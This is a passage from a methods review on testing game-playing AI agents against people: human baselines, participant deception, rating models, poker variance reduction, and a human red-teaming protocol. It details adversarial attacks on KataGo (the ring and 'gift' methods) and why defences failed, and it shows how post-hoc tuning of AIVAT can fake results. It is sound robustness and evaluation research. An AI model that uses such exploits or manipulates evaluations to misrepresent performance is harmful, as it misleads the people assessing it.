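The mean is 6.2 soups. An agent that averages 9 with the same partner outscores 79 of the 100 people. But everyone in the top tenth delivers at least 12, and the record is 20.

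Recruitment alone could make this agent look strong or weak. The 45 weakest players average 3.1 soups, about a third of the agent's score, but the agent scores about a third less than the 12 strongest, who average 13.3. "Human level" has no meaning unless researchers specify the population (novices, regular players, experts or champions) and the statistic, such as the mean or the top tenth.

Comparing a human record with an agent's average score can be unfair, because records tend to rise as more people play and a record game usually includes some luck, which the average does not. It would be fairer to compare the best of 100 human games with the best of 100 games by the agent.

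The word "expert" is also vague. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to state each expert group's field and its education or experience. For game players, the equivalent is a rating or a number of hours played.

Some claims about human performance are based on tests of very few people. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) mention a claim of better-than-human image classification that was based on testing one person. They also advise researchers not to use members of their own team as participants. By that rule, the lead developer's three wins in Hawili and colleagues' arena game don't establish a human level of performance.

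### Finding players and checking their skill

Most studies recruit from online marketplaces, universities or communities of players. Zhang and colleagues recruited people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. University samples are usually younger. The 36 people in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) were aged 18 to 31, and 63.9% did not know the game Overcooked. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) recruited at a university in Shanghai. Of the 130 people whose experience it lists, 70 had never played Overcooked and seven considered themselves experts.

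Samples like these mainly show how an agent performs with beginners, which is useful if beginners will use the agent. Communities of players can supply experts, but their members often share conventions, and in a shared game those conventions can matter as much as skill.

Researchers should recruit all the groups in a comparison from one pool and assign people to them at random. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited people for human pairs and people for human–AI pairs through separate advertisements, so any difference between the two kinds of pair could be partly due to who answered each advertisement.

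Asking people to rate their own skill is easy but imprecise, because beginners may not know what good play looks like. A rating from a games website or a short test against a fixed program is better. Researchers who select the top scorers on such a test need fresh games to measure those players' skill, because some of them were lucky the first time and will score lower the second.

### Teaching and practice

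A tutorial has to cover the rules, the controls and the scoring, and a quiz can check whether players understood it. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) used a game in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared account. Before the game began, each person had to calculate their income for a typical round, and anyone who failed three times in a row could not play. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check that people understand the task, the equipment works and the pay is fair.

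Tutorials can also teach too much. A tip such as "pass the onions across the counter" gives everyone the same convention, which may suit one of the agents. Practising with an agent from the test has a similar effect, because people learn its habits. In a test of zero-shot coordination, people can practise alone or with a scripted partner that doesn't appear later.

The amount of practice can change the result. In McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked study, each person played 20 games with the same partner. Human pairs improved steadily, while human–AI pairs showed no significant change, so the gap between them changed over the 20 games. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid what people were learning.

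Scores that stay flat don't prove that people have had enough practice. People improved little over 30 points of a volleyball game, for example, which McDonald and Gonzalez attribute to a hard task and a short session. Publishing the scores for each game is safer than calling the players "experienced".

People also gain experience during the test. Each of Zhang and colleagues' participants played six agents, so they started the sixth game with five more games of practice than they had at the first. Varying the order of the agents from person to person prevents the same agent from always getting the most practised players.

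### Pay tied to the score

Training makes an agent pursue its reward, but a person may just want to finish, or to see what happens when they block the other cook. A well-designed bonus gives people a reason to pursue the same goal as the agent. Zhang and colleagues instead paid everyone $11, whatever their score.

McDonald and Gonzalez paid players $1.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a bonus of up to $1.50. In volleyball, the bonus was 5 cents a point over 30 points, so a player had to win every point to earn the maximum. In Overcooked, it was 3 cents a dish over 20 games, so a player could earn the maximum with 50 dishes, or 2.5 a game. If every dish the team delivered counted, a good team would have reached the limit well before the end and then had no financial reason to keep trying.

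The bonus should also depend on the same score as the agent's reward, which in a shared game is the team's return. Over the 20 Overcooked games, people made a growing share of the deliveries without raising the team's total. Paying them for their own deliveries would have rewarded a change that didn't help the team.

### Exclusions and ethical approval

Researchers have to exclude some players, such as those who walk away from the keyboard. They should set the exclusion rules before seeing any results, ideally in a preregistration, a dated public record of the plan. Otherwise they can choose, even unintentionally, the rule that gives the result they hoped for. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, the statistical significance of the advantage over self-play depended on whether the analysis included uncooperative games.

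Exclusion rules based on behaviour, such as inactivity or failed attention checks, are safer than rules based on scores. In the invented kitchen, dropping the 20 people who delivered only two soups would raise the human mean from 6.2 to 7.3. But rules based on behaviour can still exclude a larger share of one group than another. McDonald and Gonzalez's rules removed 6 of 29 people who played Overcooked with the agent, but only 2 of 20 human pairs.

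When one person leaves a group game, researchers can lose the other players too. Mutzner and colleagues put three people and one program in each group and ended the session for the whole group if a person dropped out. Of the 310 people who began, 246 completed the group game, a loss of 21%. If each person leaves independently with probability p, a group of three people finishes with probability (1 − p)³, so a 21% loss requires only about 7% of players to leave by choice.

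An ethics committee has to approve the plan before recruitment begins. It checks what people consent to, what risks they face and how researchers will handle their data. Studies that mislead participants need a stronger justification.

### Whether to say which players are artificial

If researchers replace a person with an agent and announce it, they change both who is playing and what the other players believe about that player. Either change could cause a difference in the results. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary what the other players are told independently of whether the player is a person or an agent.

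In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Half the people played with another person and half with a learning program. The researchers told about half of each group that they had the other kind of partner.

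People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with a person. But believing that their partner was a program lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel the program's advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the program like a human made no difference.

The effect of belief is even clearer when every player is human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round and the others £0.879, a gap of about 18% that didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups where most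 players were labelled human.

An agent that bargained exactly like a person could therefore earn less just because of its label. This doesn't happen in every game. Mutzner and colleagues labeled the same program as human in some groups and as AI in others, and any effect on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. They added the statistical test for this result after preregistering the study. They think the label had so little effect because players saw only the group's total, so nobody could tell how much the program had contributed.

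*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a prisoner's dilemma with messages, with 1,152 participants. Models instructed to be fair won as much cooperation as people did, even when participants knew they were playing with a model. Models instructed to be purely cooperative or selfish won less. The main results were the same when the researchers withheld the partner's identity without lying about it.

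Other null results are weaker. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* reports that labelling the programs in a sharing game had no significant effect. In one version, average wealth was 227.9 with hidden programs and 247.7 with labelled ones. The standard errors are about 15 each, so the data are compatible with labelling changing wealth by anything from a 10% loss to a 27% gain.

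Players' beliefs about whether a partner is human can change how they play, so researchers are tempted to pass agents off as people. But participants cannot consent to a deception they don't know about. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't solve this by asking its partner for permission to pose as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine.

Ethics committees sometimes allow deception. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers falsely told participants that AI was helping them. They justified this as harmless and necessary to the study, explained the deception afterwards and gave participants a second chance to withdraw. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI posed as a person in a chat game under a separate ethics protocol. A supervisor watched live and could stop the game, and researchers asked participants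 about their suspicions before telling them the truth.

Most tests of game-playing agents don't require researchers to deceive the human players. Researchers can tell everyone beforehand that the other players may be people or programs, and that they will learn which at the end. Players then have roughly the same beliefs about who they are playing with, whether it is a person or a program. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) supports this approach. People trusted a partner less when they knew it was an AI, but when they knew only that it might be one, expected payoffs were no different from those between people.

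The statement has to be true, so some of the other players must be people. Staging can mislead participants even when every statement is true. McDonald and Gonzalez showed people in the human–AI condition a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds. This made their experience similar to that of human pairs, but it also suggested that the program was looking for another person. Participants may guess correctly, so it makes sense to ask what they believed before revealing the answer. In Mutzner and colleagues' study, 18.6% of participants doubted the description of their group. The main analysis included them, as planned, and excluding them didn't change the findings.

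Hiding that a player is an AI is the wrong choice when people will know this in practice, because their reaction to knowing is part of what the test should measure.

### Skill and concealment in a Hanabi study

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested two agents in two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. The agents are now old, but the study remains useful because it hid their identities from the players and reported results by player skill. The simpler agent learned to play with a model that imitated people. The other, piKL3, learned with models that imitated several skill levels, and it searched ahead during play while staying close to moves a person might make.

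The researchers recruited 56 "testers" through Reddit, a games website, social media and Discord, a chat service. Each tester played with both agents and with one human expert, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Every player had a random username, and nobody could chat.

Response times could still have exposed the agents, so each agent waited before moving. The typical wait was proportional to the entropy of its preferences over moves:

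H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the weight on move i. With two equally good moves, H is 0.69. With weights of 99% and 1%, it is 0.056, so the agent waits about a twelfth as long. The delays made the agents hesitate over close decisions, as people often do, and hid the fact that one agent needed more computing time than the other. They couldn't hide an unusual style of play.

The table shows average scores out of 25. A team that made three mistakes scored zero.

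| Testers' own rating | Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed human experts with a diverse group of players. The average supports this only weakly. The lead is 2.64 points, about 1.4 times its standard error if one treats the two sets of games as independent. It also depends on the mix of testers. If a share e of them are experts and the rest keep the same proportions, the expected scores are

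human expert: 11.67 + 11.47e
piKL3: 16.48 + 2.81e

In this sample e was 25%, and the human experts would be ahead if it were above about 56%. Recruiting only on Discord, where enthusiasts discuss conventions, might have reversed the main result.

Hu and colleagues think experts did well together because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions. They also note that advanced players seldom choose the two-player version and mostly play with people they know. Five hundred hours of Hanabi had made these people experts at the game, but not at playing with strangers. Researchers who describe a player as "expert level" in a cooperative game therefore have to specify the partner too.

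In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They earned $0.60 a point, or $15 for a perfect game, whereas testers in the first experiment had received a gift card for finishing. The experts averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent (p = 0.097). Hiding the partner's identity mattered less here because the experts knew both partners were AIs, so any prejudice against AI should have affected both about equally.

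Expert testers had averaged only 19.29 with piKL3 in the first experiment. The comparison doesn't show that openness raised the score, because the pay, the amount of practice and the definition of "expert" may also have changed.

### What to report about the players

Published human baselines often leave out most of this information. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline. Of those, 28 didn't give the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit.

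Kang and colleagues also showed, though not with game benchmarks, how much the conditions under which people are tested can matter. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 scored higher than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

McCaslin and colleagues say a report should include, at a minimum, the number of people, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. A complete report also covers how researchers recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty in the scores, the time people actually took and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, researchers should explain why and offer another comparison. For further guidance, McCaslin and colleagues point to a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues.

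STREAM covers tests that people take alone. A report on a game also has to describe practice, partners and what the players knew about one another.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| People at each stage | 366 entered, 310 began and 236 remained in the analysis (Mutzner and colleagues) |
| Skill, and how researchers judged it | More than 500 hours for the experts, self-rating for the testers (Hu and colleagues) |
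| Teaching and practice | One tutorial round, then one game with each of six agents (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Pay | $1.50, plus up to $1.50 for the score (McDonald and Gonzalez) |
| Partners or opponents | Two people, the same for all ten rounds (Godazgar and colleagues) |
| What players knew about them | Identity disclosed in one setting and withheld in another (Wang and colleagues) |
| Score and uncertainty | 17.18 points, with a standard error of 1.28 (Hu and colleagues) |

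## Measuring strength and finding weaknesses in games against people

Games against people can show how often an agent wins and whether anyone can learn to beat it reliably. An agent with a very high win rate may still be easy to beat for the few people who know how. Evaluators need a fixed schedule and many opponents to estimate the win rate, but finding a weakness requires people who are free to experiment, fail and tell each other what worked.

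### Designing the match

A fair schedule repeats each opening with the sides swapped, but a person who replays an opening from the other side remembers what happened the first time. Evaluators can avoid this by having one person play the opening against the agent from the left and another play it from the right. Any advantage in the position still helps the agent once and hurts it once.

A hundred games against one person show how well the agent plays against that person. It may do better or worse against other people of similar skill because their habits differ, so a claim about "experts" should be based on games against several of them.

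Before play begins, evaluators should also set the openings, the number of games and the treatment of draws. If they instead check the result ten times during a match and stop as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, they have about a 19% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally strong players.

### Turning wins into ratings

When several people and agents have played one another, evaluators usually summarise the results as ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength, s, and assumes that A beats B with probability

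P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The Elo system, familiar from chess, puts the same model on a more convenient scale. If R is a player's rating and s = 10^(R/400), the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A player with a 200-point rating lead is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, of decisive games (those that aren't draws). If a program wins 15 of 20 decisive games against a player rated 1,500, its estimated lead is 400 log₁₀(15/5), or about 191 points.

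With many players, a computer finds the ratings that make all the results most likely. Hawili and colleagues do this for their arena tournament, using an extension of the model that allows for draws. To see how far chance could move a rating, they refit all the ratings 5,000 times, each time on a new random sample of the games played. The teams played games in pairs, swapping sides between the two, and each sample keeps the pairs together because the two games are related. In a match with people, evaluators should likewise sample by person, keeping all of each person's games together.

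A rating has meaning only among players connected by games. Hawili and colleagues set the average of their nine entrants at 1,200, which puts the best team at 1,441. Nobody can compare that figure with a person's rating until people have played enough games against those teams.

For games with more than two players, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a full order of finish:

P(1 first, 2 second, …, n last) = ∏ᵢ sᵢ / (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sₙ)

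In this model, each player's chance of winning is proportional to their strength. Second place is then drawn from the remaining players in the same way, and so on. If A has strength 2 and B, C and D each have strength 1, A wins with probability 2/5, and the exact order A, B, C, D has probability 2/5 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/15. In the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, where people won 41.5% of four-player games, the model would put people about 131 points above three equal opponents. But the model assumes that adding a player never changes the relative chances of the others, which is false when players gang up on the leader.

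### How many games are enough

Three wins in three games give only a rough estimate of a player's strength. A player who wins each game with probability p wins all three with probability p³. This is 2.5% when p is about 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from 29% to 100%. In Elo terms, the winner could be anything from about 150 points weaker than the loser to stronger by any margin.

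Evaluators need far more games to detect a small advantage than a large one. The table shows how many independent games they need for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 70% | 147 | about 47 |
| 80% | 241 | about 20 |

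Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. A person takes an hour to play one round of the arena game, so detecting a 55% win rate would take 780 hours of play.

These figures assume that each game is a fresh piece of evidence, but games by the same person resemble one another, because a skilled person tends to win most of them. If n people play m games each and the correlation between two games by the same person is r, the games are worth about

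n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ninety games from 15 people, six each, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth 90/2.5 = 36. Playing more games with the same 15 people doesn't help much, because the total can never exceed 15/0.3 = 50. Ninety people who played once each would provide the full 90.

### Removing luck from poker results

Luck makes strength much harder to measure in poker. Four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, a leading poker program. Claudico lost by more than nine big blinds (a compulsory bet) per hundred hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

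Their method, the action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. It begins with a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any position. For each random event, such as a deal, the method adds a correction:

correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

Suppose good and bad cards are equally likely, and the value function assigns +10 chips to good cards and −10 to bad cards, so the average value before the deal is zero.

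| Cards dealt | Actual result | Correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| Bad | −7 | +10 | +3 |

The actual and corrected results both average 2.5 chips, but the corrected results barely vary. A poor value function removes less of the noise, but it keeps the average right and so doesn't favour either player. With estimates of +4 and −4, for example, the corrected results would be +8 and −3, which still average 2.5.

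AIVAT also corrects for luck in the agent's own random choices. If the agent bluffs 30% of the time in some position, the evaluator knows that probability and can correct for whether it happened to bluff this time. Nobody knows these probabilities for a person, so the luck in the person's choices remains.

AIVAT also corrects for the agent's hidden cards. The person couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT replaces the single result with an average over all the hands the agent could have held, weighted by how likely the agent was to hold each one and play it as it did.

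Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT could cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar gain in a separate test, where AIVAT lowered the standard deviation of a million self-play games by 68%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this reduction would cut it to about a tenth (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

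The AIVAT correction can change the apparent winner. Pluribus, a poker program, lost chips overall when it played against five professionals at a time, but after the correction it came out as the stronger player, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) recount in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. Kim and Sandholm also show how someone could fake such a reversal. They tuned the value function on the same 10,000 hands they were evaluating until every player appeared to win more than two big blinds a hand. Players cannot all win in a game where one player's gain is another's loss, and they consider even a tenth of a big blind a hand immense. With other settings, Kim and Sandholm obtained overwhelming "evidence" both that each player was winning and that the same player was losing.

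The original Pluribus analysis was sound, and Kim and Sandholm used its data only for demonstration. They advise choosing the value function before seeing the hands and not changing it afterward. They also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates are uncertain, which reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43% but can introduce some bias. None of these methods removes the differences between people, so a test against four professionals still samples only four people, however many hands they play.

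### One expert against the best arena team

Detailed records can make a few games more informative even when the game has no cards or dice, as in the arena game of Hawili and colleagues. Their expert beat the top learned team 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. In 960 games on the same maps, no program had beaten that team by more than 14 points, a margin the expert exceeded twice. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, since the expert also alternated between the two ends of the map and the researchers declared the random seeds before play.

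It is less clear what the expert was better at. The expert was the game's lead developer, controlled all five fighters, and had no time limit for thinking. Any of these advantages could have won games even if the agents' tactics had no weakness. The records help to separate these explanations. Each fighter has one especially powerful ability, usable only once every 30 ticks, and the two sides used these abilities very differently.

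| Measure | Expert | Learned team |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful abilities used within four ticks of a teammate's | 89% | 57% |
| Powerful abilities used on the first possible tick | 25% | 51% |
| Mage's damage boosts started with an enemy in reach | 14 of 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Badly hurt teammates healed within two ticks | 74% | 49% |

The expert used powerful abilities within four ticks of a teammate's more often than the roughly 60% expected if each fighter's timings were shifted at random, so the expert clearly coordinated them. The learned team's rate was 57%, which was no better than chance. Joint control could explain this difference.

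The Mage's boost raises its damage by half for five ticks, but the learned Mage started all 16 of its boosts when it could not reach an enemy. Joint control can't explain this mistake, because a person who controlled only the Mage and had a few seconds per move could avoid it. The wasted boosts are the best candidate for a real weakness, although the evidence comes from only three games. The researchers could check for the same mistake in their records of the team's games against programs, without recruiting anyone.

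Testing the other explanations requires more people. Having five experts control one fighter each would remove the advantage of joint control, and a time limit would remove the advantage of unlimited time to think. Games with experts who didn't help design the game would show whether ordinary skill is enough to win. So far, the three games show that the top team can be beaten and suggest where to look for weaknesses.

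### Pairs of people against three kinds of agent

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, tested agents against a broader group of people in a shooting game between two teams of two. A team wins by occupying a goal zone for a total of eight seconds, and loses half its progress whenever one of its members dies. If neither team wins within 60 seconds, the game is a draw.

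The researchers, from the games company Electronic Arts and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, compared three kinds of agent. The first follows hand-written rules in a fixed order of priority. The second is a single network that learned the whole game by trial and error. The third is a hybrid: a language model chooses one of four trained skills for each agent about twice a second. Fifteen people played against all three kinds in varying order, and each kind also played 1,000 games against each of the others.

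| Agent team | Won against people | Won against rules | Won against single network | Won against hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 25.6% | 46.4% | 67.0% | – |
| Rules | 13.3% | – | 72.2% | 51.5% |
| Single network | 1.1% | 16.8% | – | 19.2% |

People beat all three agents, but the agents' results against one another did not reliably predict their results against people. The rule-based agent did slightly better than the hybrid in games against each other, though not significantly (p = 0.103), while the hybrid won almost twice as many games against people as the rule-based agent did. The single network won between a sixth and a fifth of its games against the other agents and one of its 90 games against people.

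In games between agents, the single network killed about two opponents for every death, the best ratio of the three. But it tended to shoot from a distance instead of entering the goal zone. One participant noticed that "they did not challenge the capture point after we were on it". People could win by taking the zone and staying there. The network had trained against copies of itself and then against a simple scripted team, and neither stage taught it to deal with opponents who did this.

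The hybrid won 23 of 90 games, which gives a 95% interval for its win rate of about 18% to 35% if every game is independent. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the 90 games give only as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to 14% to 42%. The single network is still clearly worse than the hybrid, but the hybrid's lead over the rules becomes uncertain, with p rising from about 0.04 to 0.19. Comparing each person's results against the two agents would be a better test, because it would remove differences in skill between people.

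The number of separate games may also have been lower than 90. A participant's comment implies six games against each agent, which makes 90 for 15 people. But each human team had two members, so if participants teamed up with one another, the 90 results would count each shared game twice, once for each partner.

### Ten wins in a row against OpenAI Five

An average win rate depends on who happens to play. If w(ρ) is the share of games against opponents of type ρ, and u(π, ρ) is the agent's win rate against them, the average is

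W(π) = Σ w(ρ) × u(π, ρ)

Opponents who always beat the agent hardly affect this average if they are rare. Exploitability, by contrast, depends only on the best possible reply, however few people know it.

An AI can win nearly all its games against people and still have weaknesses that some players can exploit repeatedly. After its program OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row, as Canaan and colleagues note.

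With the average opponent's 0.6% chance of winning each game, that team would have had about a 6 in 10²³ chance of winning ten in a row. Luck can't explain the streak, even with a very large number of teams trying. The team was either far stronger than the others or had found something that worked repeatedly, and we can't tell which from the win rates alone. If it was a method others could copy, the program's 99.4% win rate would have fallen as more teams learned it, even if the program stayed the same.

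### People learn to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, researchers could see exactly what the winning method was. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

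KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits per move, well above what it needs to be superhuman, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. It still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is a weak Go player that loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

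No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A 97.3% win rate would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo and therefore far above every human player, yet amateurs beat the attacker. Exploitability is a better measure here. If players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points.

People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. Pelrine won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which is enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring method against KataGo and four other strong Go programs.

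KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A program found it by training against a fixed opponent, and people then learned to exploit it from the game records.

### The defences so far

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which the May 2023 network beat in 94.1% of games without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

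In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own continued training on ring positions. For the second, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker to beat it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old kind caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three often enough to show that the weakness remained.

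| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The rows involve different attackers, so the May 2024 network is not necessarily weaker than its predecessor. All these attacks use some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, called the "gift", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched further.

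The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation. But the defended programs learned to resist only particular forms of the ring, whereas a person who understands one form can handle the others. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share.

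These are the latest published tests of such defences, and they are more than two years old. KataGo's networks are still in training, so the current ones may be harder to beat, but only new attacks would show whether they are.

### A protocol for finding weaknesses

When Pelrine tried to repeat the newer attacks by hand, Tseng and colleagues recorded the failures as well as the successes.

| Attack | Program | Visits per move | Result for Pelrine |
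|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, no wins |
| Ring, with a complicated shape | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Ring, larger | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring | Vision transformer | 65,536 | Won, with the least difficulty |

If the number of attempts isn't reported, a win after more than 20 tries looks the same as a win on the third. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A single win therefore shows that a person can beat the agent this way, but not that they can do it reliably.

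An evaluator can build a wider search around the same kind of record:

1. Freeze the agent. Save its exact version, its search or reasoning limit and the rules of the game, so that everyone attacks the same opponent.
2. Recruit several people with different styles, and set the number of games each may play. Pay for reproducible discoveries as well as wins, so that people try unusual ideas.
3. Let people search alone at first. Before each game, they write down what they plan to try. Afterwards they record the result, including failures and abandoned games.
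4. Share the discoveries on a recorded date. Give everyone the game records and note who learned which method from whom.
5. Retest each method in a fixed number of new games, from new openings and on both sides. Include people who didn't discover it, because a method that only its inventor can use is a smaller risk.
6. Repair the agent and test again. First replay the known method, then give people and programs time to adapt it.

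The log should separate games played before players shared a weakness from those played after. The earlier games show how likely people are to find the weakness on their own, and the later ones show how much damage it does once people know about it. Neither set should count toward the agent's average win rate, because the players are deliberately trying odd things.

Counting wins separately for each person also prevents a misleading overall rate. If five people each play 20 retests, and one wins 18 while the others win none, the overall rate is only 18%, but the agent has a serious weakness against that one person. The evaluator can then ask what the successful player does differently and teach it to the others.

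Some discoveries can become permanent tests that need no people. Hawili and colleagues designed eight nearly lost arena positions, each with a winning sequence verified against a scripted opponent. Their nine tournament entrants won 23 of 18,432 games from these positions, and none did significantly better from any position than a player choosing random legal moves. Developers can repeat such tests after every change to an agent, but they should keep some of the positions out of training, because KataGo's history shows that an agent can learn the exact examples without learning the general lesson.

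Programs can also search directly for situations that an agent handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied collection of such situations without training an opponent. People can then try to reach those situations in normal play to test whether an opponent could exploit them.

A search for weaknesses that finds none is hard to interpret. If 100 attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3% for those people, using the ideas they tried. This puts no limit on exploitability, since a better idea might succeed every time. Evaluators should therefore report how many people tried, how long they had, which methods they used and whether a program helped them.

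## Measuring teamwork in games alongside people

When a person and an agent play on the same side, researchers can't score them against each other, so they usually record what the team achieves and then ask the person what the agent was like as a partner. These two measures can give different results, and both may fail to show how much the agent contributed and which player adjusted to the other.

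### The standard procedure

Most recent studies use much the same design. A person completes a tutorial and then plays with each of several agents. The order of the agents varies from person to person, and the screen doesn't show which training method produced each agent. Games have a fixed length, and the person rates each agent soon after playing with it.

Having each person play with every agent separates the agents' quality from the person's skill. Suppose 73 people each play with two agents, and scores with either agent have a standard deviation of 40 points. If researchers treat the two sets of scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the agents is

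40 × √(2/73) ≈ 6.6 points

But a good cook tends to score well with both agents. If the correlation between a person's two scores is r, subtracting one from the other within each person gives a standard error of

40 × √(2(1 − r)/73)

With r = 0.5, this is 4.7 points, which is as precise as an unpaired comparison with twice as many people. For more than two agents, researchers can fit a model in which

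score = overall average + agent + place in the order + person + chance

The "person" term accounts for differences in skill, and the "place in the order" term accounts for the effects of practice. If everyone plays several games with the same agent, the model also needs a term for each combination of person and agent, because some people work unusually well with a particular agent.

Six agents can appear in 720 orders, so random orders can leave one agent with more than its share of late games. Researchers can avoid this with a Latin square, a set of six orders in which every agent appears once in each position. A balanced version also makes each agent follow every other agent equally often. This matters because someone who has just learned to stand aside for one agent may keep doing so with the next.

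### The cross-environment co-play study

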